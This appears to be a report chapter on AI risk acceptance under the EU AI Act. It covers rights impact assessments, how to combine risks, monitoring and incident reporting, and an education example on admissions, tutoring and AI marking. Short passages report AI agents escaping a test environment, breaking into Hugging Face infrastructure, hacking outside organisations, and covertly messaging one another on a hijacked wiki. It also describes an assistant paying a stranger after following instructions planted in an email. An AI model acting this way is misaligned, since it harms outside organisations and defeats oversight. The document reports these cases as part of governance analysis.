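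One proposal is to use court rulings to rank the severity of harms to fundamental rights without measuring it. Each ruling that one right outweighs another in a particular case gives part of the ranking, and an assessor can combine many such rulings into a rough scale. The scale needs no unit of measurement, but because it is ordinal, it cannot show whether one eviction is worse than 50 suspended payments.

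In December 2025, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to rights impact assessments. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), organisations following the guide hold structured discussions about the severity and likelihood of each impact with the people it may harm or their representatives. They then adopt and monitor safeguards, document the process and publish information about it. The assessment comes before deployment, so an organisation can still decide not to deploy the system.

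The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a similar, non-binding method called HUDERIA, which its AI committee adopted in November 2024. HUDERIA adds probability to the UN's three criteria and starts from the context in which people will use the system. FRA's procedure has four steps: describe the system and its purpose, identify who is likely to be affected, assess and reduce the impact on each right, and make a final assessment. The last step is closest to the Charter because the assessor asks whether the interference is needed and whether its benefits justify it, including when compared with ways of reaching the goal without AI. Of the three methods, FRA's has the clearest rule for the final decision, while the guide's strength is the role it gives affected people. An assessor could sensibly use them together.

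Methods for assessing risks to fundamental rights take more skill than a template suggests. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) cites a pilot of a Dutch method in which some government organisations lacked the expertise to carry it out. An adviser interviewed by the agency uses questions about 50 rights, and saves time by first asking what the system does and where, to rule out irrelevant rights. This shortcut helps little with a general-purpose assistant, because almost any right could matter in one of its uses.

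The draft European standard on AI risk management has an annex on fundamental rights, Annex C, but only its headings are freely available. CEN-CENELEC's list of headings covers who bears legal obligations to respect rights, the "scope", "strength" and "character" of each right, how to set acceptability criteria for interferences, and the extent of an interference. The headings suggest that the nature of the right matters as well as the size of the interference. However, the annex is informative, which means it offers guidance without adding requirements. A company could therefore follow the standard and still set its own limit for discrimination in much the same way as its limit for physical injuries such as burns.

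### What providers and deployers do now

The agency's report shows that practice is far from any of these methods. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers held 38 interviews with experts and with providers and deployers of AI systems likely to count as high-risk. The systems were used for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement or public benefits in one or more of Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The researchers also spoke to 18 members of the public in focus groups and interviews.

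None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. More of them knew about discrimination than in a similar study in 2020, but this did not always change what they did. One employer measured bias by gender and age, and no new process or policy followed. Hardly anyone thought of the rights specific to their own field. Nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and nobody in public benefits mentioned the right to social assistance. (The interviews in education showed the same pattern.)

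Some interviewees also judged impacts too narrowly. A provider of software that identifies an asylum seeker's dialect saw no risk to the right to asylum, then acknowledged that the result might influence the decision. An expert explained that if the software fails to recognise the dialect, officials may presume that the applicant is lying. Providers will miss this kind of harm if they don't consider how officials act on the software's results.

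Many interviewees relied on human oversight as their main safeguard. FRA warns that oversight cannot be the only safeguard, because people tend to trust a system's output too much and have biases of their own. Measuring bias did not produce clear answers either. One employer had learned to choose a measure that non-technical colleagues could understand, while knowing that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". A provider that picks its measure after seeing the results can therefore pick one that favours the conclusion it wants, which is a good reason to fix the measure beforehand along with the limit.

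The sample is too small to show how common any practice is, and the Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply. Someone who doesn't mention a right in an interview may also protect it in practice. Still, the organisations worked in some of the most sensitive areas, and none of them had a structured method. An expert on employment drew a comparison with the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which involved an AI system. Nobody seemed to have asked whether the authorities were violating fundamental rights, and the expert thought the authorities would probably have dropped the plan if somebody had.

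### Whether a right can be treated as a risk

Some lawyers think rights set limits that no calculation can override. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, argues that a high risk to rights cannot be acceptable unless the Act makes an exception. Prinzie's remark about compensation suggests a similar view. This approach is attractive because it doesn't weigh the eviction of three families against the savings of 20,000 taxpayers.

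The best argument against a rule that forbids all interference with rights is that few rights are absolute. The ban on torture is, but Article 52(1) of the EU Charter allows the law to limit most other rights. An official who checks a claim by hand also interferes with the claimant's privacy, so the rule would end fraud checks. Nor can anyone prove that a system will never infringe a right by mistake, and human officials make mistakes too. The rule is still justified for the essence of each right. Even Gasiola and colleagues, who defend quantification, hold that harm to the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose.

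They favour proportionality for everything outside that core. On their reading, the Act first balances the harm to rights against the system's purpose, then weighs the resulting risk against the burden of regulation. This reading explains provisions that an absolute view cannot. For instance, the Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions but permits it for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion is the same.

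The main objection to proportionality is that the provider does the weighing. Unlike a judge, who hears both sides and has no stake in the result, a provider weighs its own product against the rights of strangers, usually before any of them has heard of it. The provider's freedom to conduct a business is also a Charter right, so cost can count in the provider's favour as part of that right, even though a strict reading of Article 9 gives cost little room. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) adds that assessing risks to rights involves many value judgements, which are hard to check from outside.

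Defenders of proportionality can argue that a provider's judgement is only provisional. Under Article 77 of the Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand a system's documentation and, in certain situations, ask the market authorities to organise technical tests. Courts make the final decision. This is a good argument where those bodies have enough staff, but FRA doubts that they do.

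A deeper criticism is that when lawyers or engineers translate rights into risks, they turn limits on conduct into quantities to minimise. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave have described rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, warn that the Act may protect rights, democracy and the rule of law far less than it promises. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, fear that a law combining product safety with fundamental rights may provide too little of both.

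In the benefits example, a household with a right can demand a reason for the decision and have a court overturn it, regardless of the statistics. That protection could be lost in a risk assessment, which counts the household as one of 940 cases that may fall within the acceptable limit. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the judgement of acceptable residual risk as the language of product safety, "not a bill of rights", and argues that no individual right can defeat a system that has passed its audit. That is true within the audit, but the household can still sue under data protection or equality law if it finds out what happened.

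Gasiola and colleagues reply that unless authorities regulate every system equally strictly, somebody has to sort the systems, and the Act does this by risk. Measuring is already part of rights law, since courts measure how serious an interference is whenever they judge whether it is proportionate. Statistics can also reveal violations that no individual could detect. A household headed by somebody born abroad sees only its own letter, but the figures for all 20,000 households show that the city checks such households four times as often.

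Yeung's criticism is therefore a stronger argument against replacing rights with risk figures than against using the figures at all. The city should keep the figures for each group and stop the checks if the figures exceed the limit it has set. It should also tell every household picked by an AI system that this happened and why, and name an official who can cancel the check. A household that shows it was picked for its surname should win its case even if the city stayed within all its limits that year.

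## Judging the total risk and reviewing it after release

A provider can accept every risk in its register and still release a system that is too dangerous. Suppose somebody uses an assistant for 200 different purposes, from planning meals to looking up medicines, and each adds one in a million to that person's risk of dying in a given year. Taken alone, each risk is about as small as the risks HSE considers broadly acceptable. Together they come to

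200 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/5,000 a year,

which is twice HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. An assessor who went through the register row by row would have approved all 200 uses.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers of the most advanced models tend to judge each risk separately in their safety frameworks, and often don't state explicitly how to combine the risks.

### When adding is right

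Adding one person's risks works if they are small and independent. The chance that at least one of the 200 kills the user is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)²⁰⁰, which is almost exactly the sum, 1 in 5,000. With larger probabilities, the sum is too high. If each of 200 failures has a 1 in 100 chance, the sum is 200 per cent, but the true chance of at least one is about 87 per cent.

The assessor also has to choose which risks to add together, and the choice depends on the type of limit. For a limit on the risk to an individual, the assessor adds the risks from uses that one person might realistically combine. If 200 people each have a different use, nobody bears the sum of all 200 risks. For a cap on total harm, the assessor adds the expected harm to everybody. Either total will be too high if it counts the same harm twice, for example by listing the same overdose under both "children's medicines" and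 "health questions at night".

Shared causes are harder to handle. Suppose each of 200 uses has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure each year, so the average is two failures a year. If the failures are unrelated, about 19 years in 20 have four or fewer. If they all come from a faulty update that breaks every use at once, 99 years in 100 have no failures and the other has 200. The average is still two, so adding up the individual risks doesn't show the chance of 200 failures in one year. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) addresses this problem in finance, where many firms may rely on the same model, and treats common exposure separately from the risk of a single agent.

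Estimates of individual risks can be too low, even before they are added together, if safeguards tend to miss the same things. Suppose an assistant drafts 10,000 dangerous answers a year, one filter stops 90 per cent of them, and a second filter also stops 90 per cent in tests. If the filters make unrelated mistakes, 100 answers get through. But if both rely on the same model, the second may catch only a fifth of what the first missed, and 800 get through.

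Some risks don't appear in any row. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, describes combinatorial risks, which arise when two or more capabilities interact. For example, reading a user's email and making payments the user requests may each be fairly safe, but an assistant that does both might pay a stranger by following instructions in an email.

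An assessor also cannot sensibly add together different kinds of harm, such as a lost school place and a scald. Ziosi and colleagues mention weighted sums as one way to combine different risks, but note that physical harms, economic harms and violations of rights may have no common measure. It is safer to keep a separate total for each kind of harm and require every total to be acceptable.

### Separate criteria for each risk and for the whole

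Makers of medical devices already judge the overall residual risk separately from individual risks. Their risk-management standard, ISO 14971, requires them to set criteria for both. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard for AI, prEN 18228, takes some of its definitions from ISO 14971 and has a similar structure. Under the draft, the provider evaluates each residual risk, checks that its risk control is complete, and then evaluates the overall residual risk.

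A provider can link the two criteria by working backwards from the total. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget, which limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute. If a person's total risk may not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year and the register lists 200 uses, each use gets an equal share of 1 in 2 million. Reserving a fifth of the budget for uses not yet found lowers each share to 1 in 2.5 million. Because *CENTRY* defines risk as expected harm, such a budget needs a separate limit on failures that could harm many people at once.

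Ziosi and colleagues also describe the "globally at least equivalent" rule, under which a risk may be acceptable if the provider has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. This is defensible when the people who bear the risk also benefit from the reduction and the harms are alike. But the assistant's better advice to parents about medicines would be a poor reason to accept more unfair rejections of school applicants. Article 9 restricts such trades for high-risk systems by requiring each relevant residual risk, as well as the total, to be acceptable.

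### What to write down

A provider that accepts a risk should record the decision so that someone else can later notice if it no longer holds. Here is a hypothetical record for the assistant that advises parents on medicines.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A child needs hospital treatment after a parent follows the assistant's advice and gives too much medicine |
| Estimate | 1.6 children a year on average, from 200,000 requests |
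| Uncertainty | 90 per cent likely to be between 0.2 and 5; nobody has measured how many parents check the packet |
| Criterion | An average of no more than 3 a year (a limit of 5, less a safety margin), fixed before testing |
| Decision-maker | The named executive who owns the risk, after a written opinion from a risk officer who does not run the product |
| Acceptance lapses if | The estimate rises above 3; requests pass 300,000 a year; the model, its tools or its languages change; or 12 months go by |

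The last row matters most for a general-purpose system, because without it an acceptance stays in force until somebody thinks of questioning it.

The decision-maker's entry should name a person rather than "the safety team", so that someone can be asked to explain any inconsistencies. The Code of Practice divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for allocating them. One way to comply is to make an executive who is not also responsible for research or products responsible for support and monitoring, including risk assessments. This separates the person who estimates the risk from the person who needs the launch, although the executive is still not independent of the company.

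### Monitoring a system whose uses keep changing

Each condition in the record needs a measurement. For the medicine assistant, the provider would count requests, have pharmacists check a random sample of answers, and break the error rate down by language and type of user. It would also measure how much traffic passes through each safeguard and log near misses, such as a wrong dose that a parent noticed in time. Reading people's health questions intrudes on their privacy, so the provider should remove names and keep the sample no larger than necessary.

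Sampling answers is not enough, because a new tool can raise the risk without making the answers any worse. Suppose the assistant can now order medicines and set reminders for each dose. Parents who follow the reminders may stop reading the packet. If the share who don't check rises from 1 in 10 to 3 in 10, the estimate triples from 1.6 to 4.8 children a year, even though the error rate is the same. A new group of users can have a similar effect, since a childminder, for example, may give the same wrong dose to five children.

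The provider should therefore reopen the assessment before it adds a tool or opens the system to a new group of users, and again if monitoring finds that a group it did not plan for has started using the system. Ziosi and colleagues describe current monitoring after release as largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised. They also consider linking usage data with data on what happened to people afterwards to be an open problem.

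### What the Code of Practice requires

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's Code requires companies to look, after release, for information that could lead them to judge a systemic risk unacceptable. Its examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, payments for finding faults, and searches of public forums and known malware for patterns of use. Unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, companies must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office explained to signatories in July 2026 how data on real use can complement tests before release.

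Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Such grounds include new tools, more computing power for each answer, changed uses, better test methods, and serious incidents or near misses. An incident involving a similar model also counts.

If the company changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other triggers, the Code requires only that it finish within "a reasonable amount of time", so the company could delay while people continue to use the model. The company must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The Code also requires a review of the company's whole safety framework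 at least once a year.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*). Such an event calls into question any earlier judgement, at OpenAI or elsewhere, that relied on test environments to contain such models.

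### Reporting serious incidents

Under the Code, a company must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. Counting from the same point, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm or an infringement of fundamental rights protections. It must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

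Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authorities under Article 73 of the AI Act. For AI in products such as medical devices, this duty and the duty to monitor have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus*. The duties in Article 9 follow two years later. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

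Even a mandatory reporting system misses incidents. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents spent two months on a dormant website, where they wrote about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, not the company's monitoring or the AI Office. It was also unclear which reporting deadline applied, because nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

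It is also uncertain whether the EU's AI rules cover unreleased models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that this question arises in the EU's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research model.

### Revising an estimate after incident reports

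Suppose during the medicine assistant's first year, the provider hears of two children who went to hospital after an overdose. To estimate how many cases it misses, the provider compares its records with those of a poisons helpline. The helpline recorded ten overdoses that followed the assistant's advice, most of them mild, and the provider had heard of two of them. So perhaps one case in five reaches the provider.

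Multiplying two reports by five gives ten children a year, but two reports are too few to justify ignoring the earlier estimate. A standard statistical method treats that estimate as if it came from a short period of earlier observation. An average of 1.6 a year, with roughly the uncertainty in the record, is worth about one case in 0.625 years. The provider adds the new reports to that case, and counts its year of monitoring as only a fifth of a year because it sees only a fifth of the cases:

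(1 + 2) ÷ (0.625 + 1 × 0.2) = 3.6 children a year.

The new average is above the criterion of 3, so the acceptance lapses. Had the provider assumed that it heard of every case, it would have calculated

(1 + 2) ÷ (0.625 + 1) = 1.8 children a year

and carried on. The true rate is still uncertain, with a 90 per cent chance of lying between about 1 and 8. The reporting share is uncertain too. If it is one in ten, the average is 4.1, and if it is two in five, the average is 2.9, just inside the criterion. Parents may also be more likely to report a hospital stay than a mild overdose, so the provider should ask hospitals directly. Meanwhile it could make the assistant refuse to calculate doses and refer parents to a pharmacist.

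A year without any reports would have lowered the estimate only from 1.6 to 1.2, because most cases are never reported to the provider.

### How reviews fail

An outsider can often spot a failed review from the dates and figures in the provider's records.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The provider moves a limit after seeing the results | The criterion has a later date than the tests, or changed between a failed test and the release |
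| Incident reports never reopen a decision | Staff close each report separately, and no acceptance has lapsed even though its conditions have occurred |
| An average hides a group | Each risk has a single error rate, with no breakdown by language, age or disability |
| Nobody judges the total | Every row has a signature, but there is no overall estimate |
| The provider treats silence as safety | The record gives a number of incidents but no estimate of the share reported |

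A provider may have good reasons to change a limit, such as a new safeguard that makes a stricter limit practical. It should give its reasons, apply the new limit from the next assessment onwards, and still report whether the existing results met the old one. But if the old limit was too lax, the provider should replace it immediately.

An update can improve the average while Polish-speaking parents get more wrong doses, as in the earlier comparison with a telephone line. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool that lets users switch from average scores to the lowest score on each test item under varied conditions. A provider could similarly score each user group separately and require the update to pass for the group with the worst result.

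## Worked example: a general-purpose assistant in education

Suppose a city in the EU gives its schools and vocational colleges one general-purpose assistant. Pupils use it to practise mathematics, teachers use it to mark essays, and the colleges' admissions office uses it to sort applications. A pupil may learn less than their homework suggests, a student may get the wrong grade, and an applicant may lose a place. Because these harms differ, each use needs its own row in the use register and its own acceptance decision.

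### Which uses are on the Act's education list

Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces point 3 of Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses in education. The list covers systems intended to decide who gets into a school or college, evaluate what students have learned, assess which level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating during tests.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* illustrates the list with examples of products. Applied to the city's assistant, they give these results.

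| What the assistant does | On the list? |
|---|---|
| Corrects a pupil who chooses to practise a language, with no certificate at the end | No |
| Answers applicants' questions about entry requirements | No |
| Compares homework with existing texts to find plagiarism | No |
| Proposes grades for tests that count towards the final mark | Yes |
| Recommends a beginner or advanced class for a new student | Yes |
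| Assigns children to schools by address and family situation | Yes, and no exemption is possible because this is profiling |
| Averages grades that teachers have already given | Yes, but exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Translates and files applicants' documents | Yes, but exempt as a preparatory task |

A teacher can move the tutoring use onto the high-risk list without changing the software. Suppose the assistant writes a report at the end of each unit on what the pupil can and cannot yet do. The use stays off the list as long as pupils use the reports only to plan their revision. It moves onto the list when a teacher who is hesitating between two grades uses the reports to decide. The Commission gives a nearly identical case as an example of a high-risk system, in which a learning assistant helps students improve but teachers also use its reports when they decide on final grades.

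The legal classification depends on the provider's intended use. If the provider offers the reports for grading, it has the duties of a high-risk provider. If it has excluded grading, a school that uses the reports for grades may take on those duties under Article 25. The risk assessment should cover grading in both cases, because it is easy to foresee that a teacher will look at the reports when grades are due. One easy safeguard is to leave out scores and anything else that resembles a grade.

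The examples also make the boundary look clearer than it is. The Act covers the evaluation of learning outcomes even when the outcomes are used only "to steer the learning process". A tutor that checks an answer and then picks the next exercise arguably does this. Yet the Commission excludes from the list a learning companion that adapts materials and pace to each student, provided it is not intended to set grades or assess learning. A court could read the Act more broadly than the Commission does, so a cautious provider would assess tutoring as thoroughly as a listed use.

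The exemption for preparatory tasks is more worrying. If the assistant only translates foreign school certificates but turns a pass into a fail, a clerk who applies the entry rules correctly will reject the applicant. The harm to the applicant is the same as if the assistant had recommended the rejection. FRA warns that preparatory tasks can influence decisions in this way. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, although it must document its reasons and register the system. One provider of software that assesses young children's reading told FRA that its product performed a narrow procedural task because it was a small part of a larger system.

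### Sorting applicants: a limit that the average passes

The figures in this case are invented. The city's colleges must admit everyone who meets the entry requirements, and 6,000 applicants do. Of these, 1,000 went to school abroad. The assistant reads the certificates and letters and wrongly recommends rejecting 120 qualified applicants. Officials review every recommended rejection and correct 70 per cent of the mistakes.

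| Where the applicant went to school | Qualified applicants | Assistant's wrongful rejections | Left after review | Rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 1.5% |
| In the country | 5,000 | 70 | 21 | 0.42% |
| All | 6,000 | 120 | 36 | 0.6% |

Before the test, the city set a limit of 1 per cent for wrongful rejections after review. The overall rate of 0.6 per cent is below the limit, but the rate for applicants who went to school abroad is 1.5 per cent. The overall rate is still low because only one in six applicants went to school abroad. If the city applies its limit to every group, as it should for a decision about access to education, the system fails.

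Human review reduced the number of errors, but applicants from schools abroad remained about 3.6 times as likely as the others to be wrongly rejected. To bring their rate down to 1 per cent, officials would have to catch 40 of the 50 mistakes instead of 35, or the assistant would have to make no more than 33. Officials miss 30 per cent of these mistakes, so just under 10 of the 33 would remain. Reducing the assistant's mistakes looks easier if most of them come from misread certificates, because the office could have a specialist read those.

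The review may also work less well for the people who need it most. Suppose officials know the local certificates well but tend to trust the assistant on foreign ones. They correct 59 of the 70 mistakes about local applicants but only 25 of the 50 about applicants who went to school abroad. The review still catches 84 of the 120 mistakes, or 70 per cent, and 36 people still lose out. But 25 of them went to school abroad, which is 2.5 per cent of that group, while the other 11 are 0.22 per cent of local applicants. The office therefore has to measure how many mistakes the review catches in each group.

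In practice, the office would not know how many errors the review missed. To estimate the number, it could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of the rejected applications again, without seeing the assistant's recommendation or the first decision. Even a complete count would leave some doubt about the following year's error rate. With 15 errors among 1,000 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.5 per cent, so the underlying rate could be just within the limit. That possibility does not justify accepting the system, because the city needs evidence that the risk is below 1 per cent, and the observed rate of 1.5 per cent suggests that it is higher.

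### Appeal, delay and remedy

The harm from a wrongful rejection depends on how soon the college corrects it. If the correction takes two weeks, the applicant will have worried for a while. If it comes after the start of term, the applicant may lose a year, and some teenagers who lose a year will not apply again.

Article 7 of the Act contains a useful checklist for this, although it is meant for the Commission when it considers adding uses to the list. The Commission must consider whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome, how much less power they have than the organisation using the system, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. A 17-year-old applicant to the only college in the region would struggle to opt out, has far less power than the college, and could not easily reverse the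 outcome.

Suppose 14 of the 21 local applicants appeal, but only 5 of the 15 from schools abroad do, because the other 10 don't know they can or assume the college is right. All the appeals succeed before term starts. That leaves 7 local applicants and 10 from schools abroad, or 0.14 per cent and exactly 1 per cent. Every group now meets the limit, but the rate for applicants from schools abroad has risen from 3.6 times the local rate to about 7 times.

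It is better to apply the limit to mistakes before any are corrected on appeal, and to use the appeal process to judge their severity. If the city counted appeals towards meeting the limit, it would be relying on teenagers to find its mistakes, and the limit would be easiest to meet for the people most able to complain. If an appeal takes two months and term starts in one, it prevents none of the lost years, but it prevents most of them if the college lets applicants start provisionally while it decides.

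People also need a reason to appeal. A deployer of an AI reading assessment told FRA that parents received a letter calling the analyses "completely objective". There was no formal complaints procedure for the results. The college's letter should instead show which certificate the assistant read and what grade it found, because an applicant can quickly spot a wrong grade that an official might miss.

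### Tutoring: trials of learning with AI

In tutoring, the main risk is that the assistant does the pupil's thinking. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. A scientific journal published the study in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, in about fifty ninth- to eleventh-grade classrooms at a large school in Turkey.

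Some pupils practised mathematics with GPT Base, a plain chat assistant. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions designed to protect learning. A comparison group had no AI. Afterwards, all the pupils worked without AI.

| | Grades while practising, compared with no AI | Later grades without AI, compared with pupils who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
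| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Loss largely avoided |

If pupils without AI would have scored 50 marks on the later test, a 17 per cent drop means a score of about 41 or 42. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the plain assistant as a crutch. The first column is as important to an assessor as the second, because homework improved most where learning did not clearly improve. Neither a pupil nor a teacher could therefore have detected the loss from the homework. The experiment covered one school, one subject and a few sessions with a model from 2023, so it cannot show what happens over several years.

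Newer trials are more encouraging. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students over three semesters. They let instructors design AI tools for their own courses and randomly chose which classes would start at once and which a term later. In supervised exams without AI, the tools raised students' scores by 0.32 standard deviations. That would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the gain may be small. (Two members of the team had also worked on the Turkish experiment.)

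Most of these instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer, a design closer to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base. The trial was too small to show which designs worked, and it covered mainly applied science and mathematics at university. Guardrails can also fail. One instructor who wanted the assistant to hold back answers said in an interview, "I changed the prompt several times, but it kept giving out details."

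*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared an hour of AI tutoring with an hour of human tutoring for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate school. Across 2,383 participants, the average gains were equivalent, and AI tutoring added about 6 percentage points compared with no tutoring. The AI tutors had only minimal instructions, so elaborate guardrails may not always be necessary. But the students took the final test straight after the session, and the researchers excluded sessions with low effort, very fast answers or frequent switching between browser tabs. The exclusions make the comparison of tutors cleaner, but they remove many of the students most likely to rely on an assistant instead of doing the work themselves.

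There is less evidence from schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Pupils with the AI tutor did at least as well as pupils who chatted with human tutors. However, a human tutor checked every AI message before the pupil saw it, approving 76.4 per cent with at most a tiny edit and intervening more in the rest. The trial therefore cannot show how pupils would have done with unedited messages. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which evaluates an AI tutor for school science in the UK, still describes evidence from ordinary school conditions as comparatively sparse.

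A further problem with a general-purpose assistant is that pupils can leave the tutoring mode and open the plain one. Suppose 30 per cent of pupils do that, the plain mode lowers their later grades by 17 per cent, as it did in Turkey, and the tutoring mode has no effect. The average loss across all pupils is then about 5 per cent, but a provider that tests only the tutoring mode would report no loss.

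### Whether lost learning is harm, and how much to allow

One argument for leaving lost learning out of a risk assessment is that nobody has been injured or refused an education. Another is that safety rules don't forbid dull textbooks, even though pupils learn less from them than from good ones. There is also no natural baseline for measuring the loss, since a pupil without the assistant might have learned from a parent or copied from a friend.

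The case for counting lost learning as a harm is stronger than the case against. Harm under the draft European standard includes interference with the right to education, and that right is worth little if a school's own tool leaves pupils less able to do the work. Pupils also cannot protect themselves, because their homework improves and hides the loss. The loss may grow too, since a pupil who has not learned fractions will struggle with algebra. A loss from one afternoon is too small to count, but a measurable loss over a term should count if a provider offers the product for learning or a school requires pupils to use it. Whether a court would call that loss an infringement of the right to education is a separate question.

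The "no worse than the existing system" criterion fits better here than a count of injuries, which is no use for setting the limit. It works only if the comparison uses tests that pupils take without AI. The city could require that pupils with the assistant score no more than 0.1 standard deviations below similar pupils who don't have it. A drop of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 46th. Choosing 0.1 is a value judgement, and parents and teachers should have a say in it.

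Checking that limit takes more pupils than most schools have. With two equal groups of *n* pupils, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations,

so a margin of 0.1 needs about 770 pupils in each group. It needs more if the city assigns whole classes, because classmates share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together. A single school therefore cannot do the test alone, but the provider or the city can.

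As in the admissions case, a limit on the average is not enough. The limit should also apply separately to the weakest fifth of pupils, for whom the city probably bought the assistant.

### Marking: close agreement in one study, large errors in another

Published results on AI marking differ so much that a provider could support almost any conclusion by choosing which study to cite. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 answers to mock versions of GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two examiners had marked each answer. On a scale where 1 means identical marks and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the examiners' agreement with each other in English was 0.65, and the best model's agreement with them was 0.75. The figures were 0.84 and 0.86 in mathematics, and 0.69 and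 0.74 in science.

All three researchers work for Medly AI, a tutoring company, and the study used the company's own mock exams. The English result rests on only eight questions. The study gives no separate figures for groups such as pupils with dyslexia or those writing in a second language. Still, the two independent sets of human marks make it a fair test of average agreement. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) similarly found that the models' errors were often within the range of variation among human markers.

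In March 2026, three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, marked 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities for *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026). The result was much less reassuring, as the models gave almost everyone a middling mark.

| Mark from the university, out of 100 | Average difference of the AI mark |
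|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 higher |
| 50 to 59 | 2.9 higher |
| 60 to 64 | 1.7 lower |
| 65 to 69 | 3.9 lower |
| 70 or above | 11.9 lower |

A student with 72, a first-class mark, would get about 60. A student with 45 would get about 57, which is also harmful because a tutor who sees 57 has no reason to offer help.

When Corsi and colleagues told the models to avoid bunching marks in the middle, no model became more accurate. Averaging the three models' marks did not remove the errors either, because all three erred in the same direction on 63.4 per cent of the assignments, compared with an expected 18.8 per cent if their errors had been independent. Getting the same mark twice from a model is not reassuring, because the models were highly consistent when they marked the same work again and so mostly repeated their errors.

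The results also varied by university, with the best method matching the human degree class for 63 per cent of assignments at Cambridge but only 37 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan. Human markers also disagree with each other, and earlier studies of comparable work found correlations between them from 0.47 to 0.93, so part of the gap could come from the human marks. A detailed national mark scheme may explain why the GCSE results were better, but giving the models the full marking criteria did not help any of them in the university study. The safest conclusion is that a school has to test the assistant on its own pupils' work, using the model and instructions it plans to use.

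That test should include the pupils' style of writing. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, took 180 answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing and changed only the style, by adding grammar mistakes, informal language or the phrasing of a non-native speaker. In essays, both models gave significantly different marks to the same content, by between 0.64 and 4.25 standard deviations, even when instructed not to. In the university study, Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of the language and found that the AI marks were linked to 20 of them, while the human marks were linked to only five.

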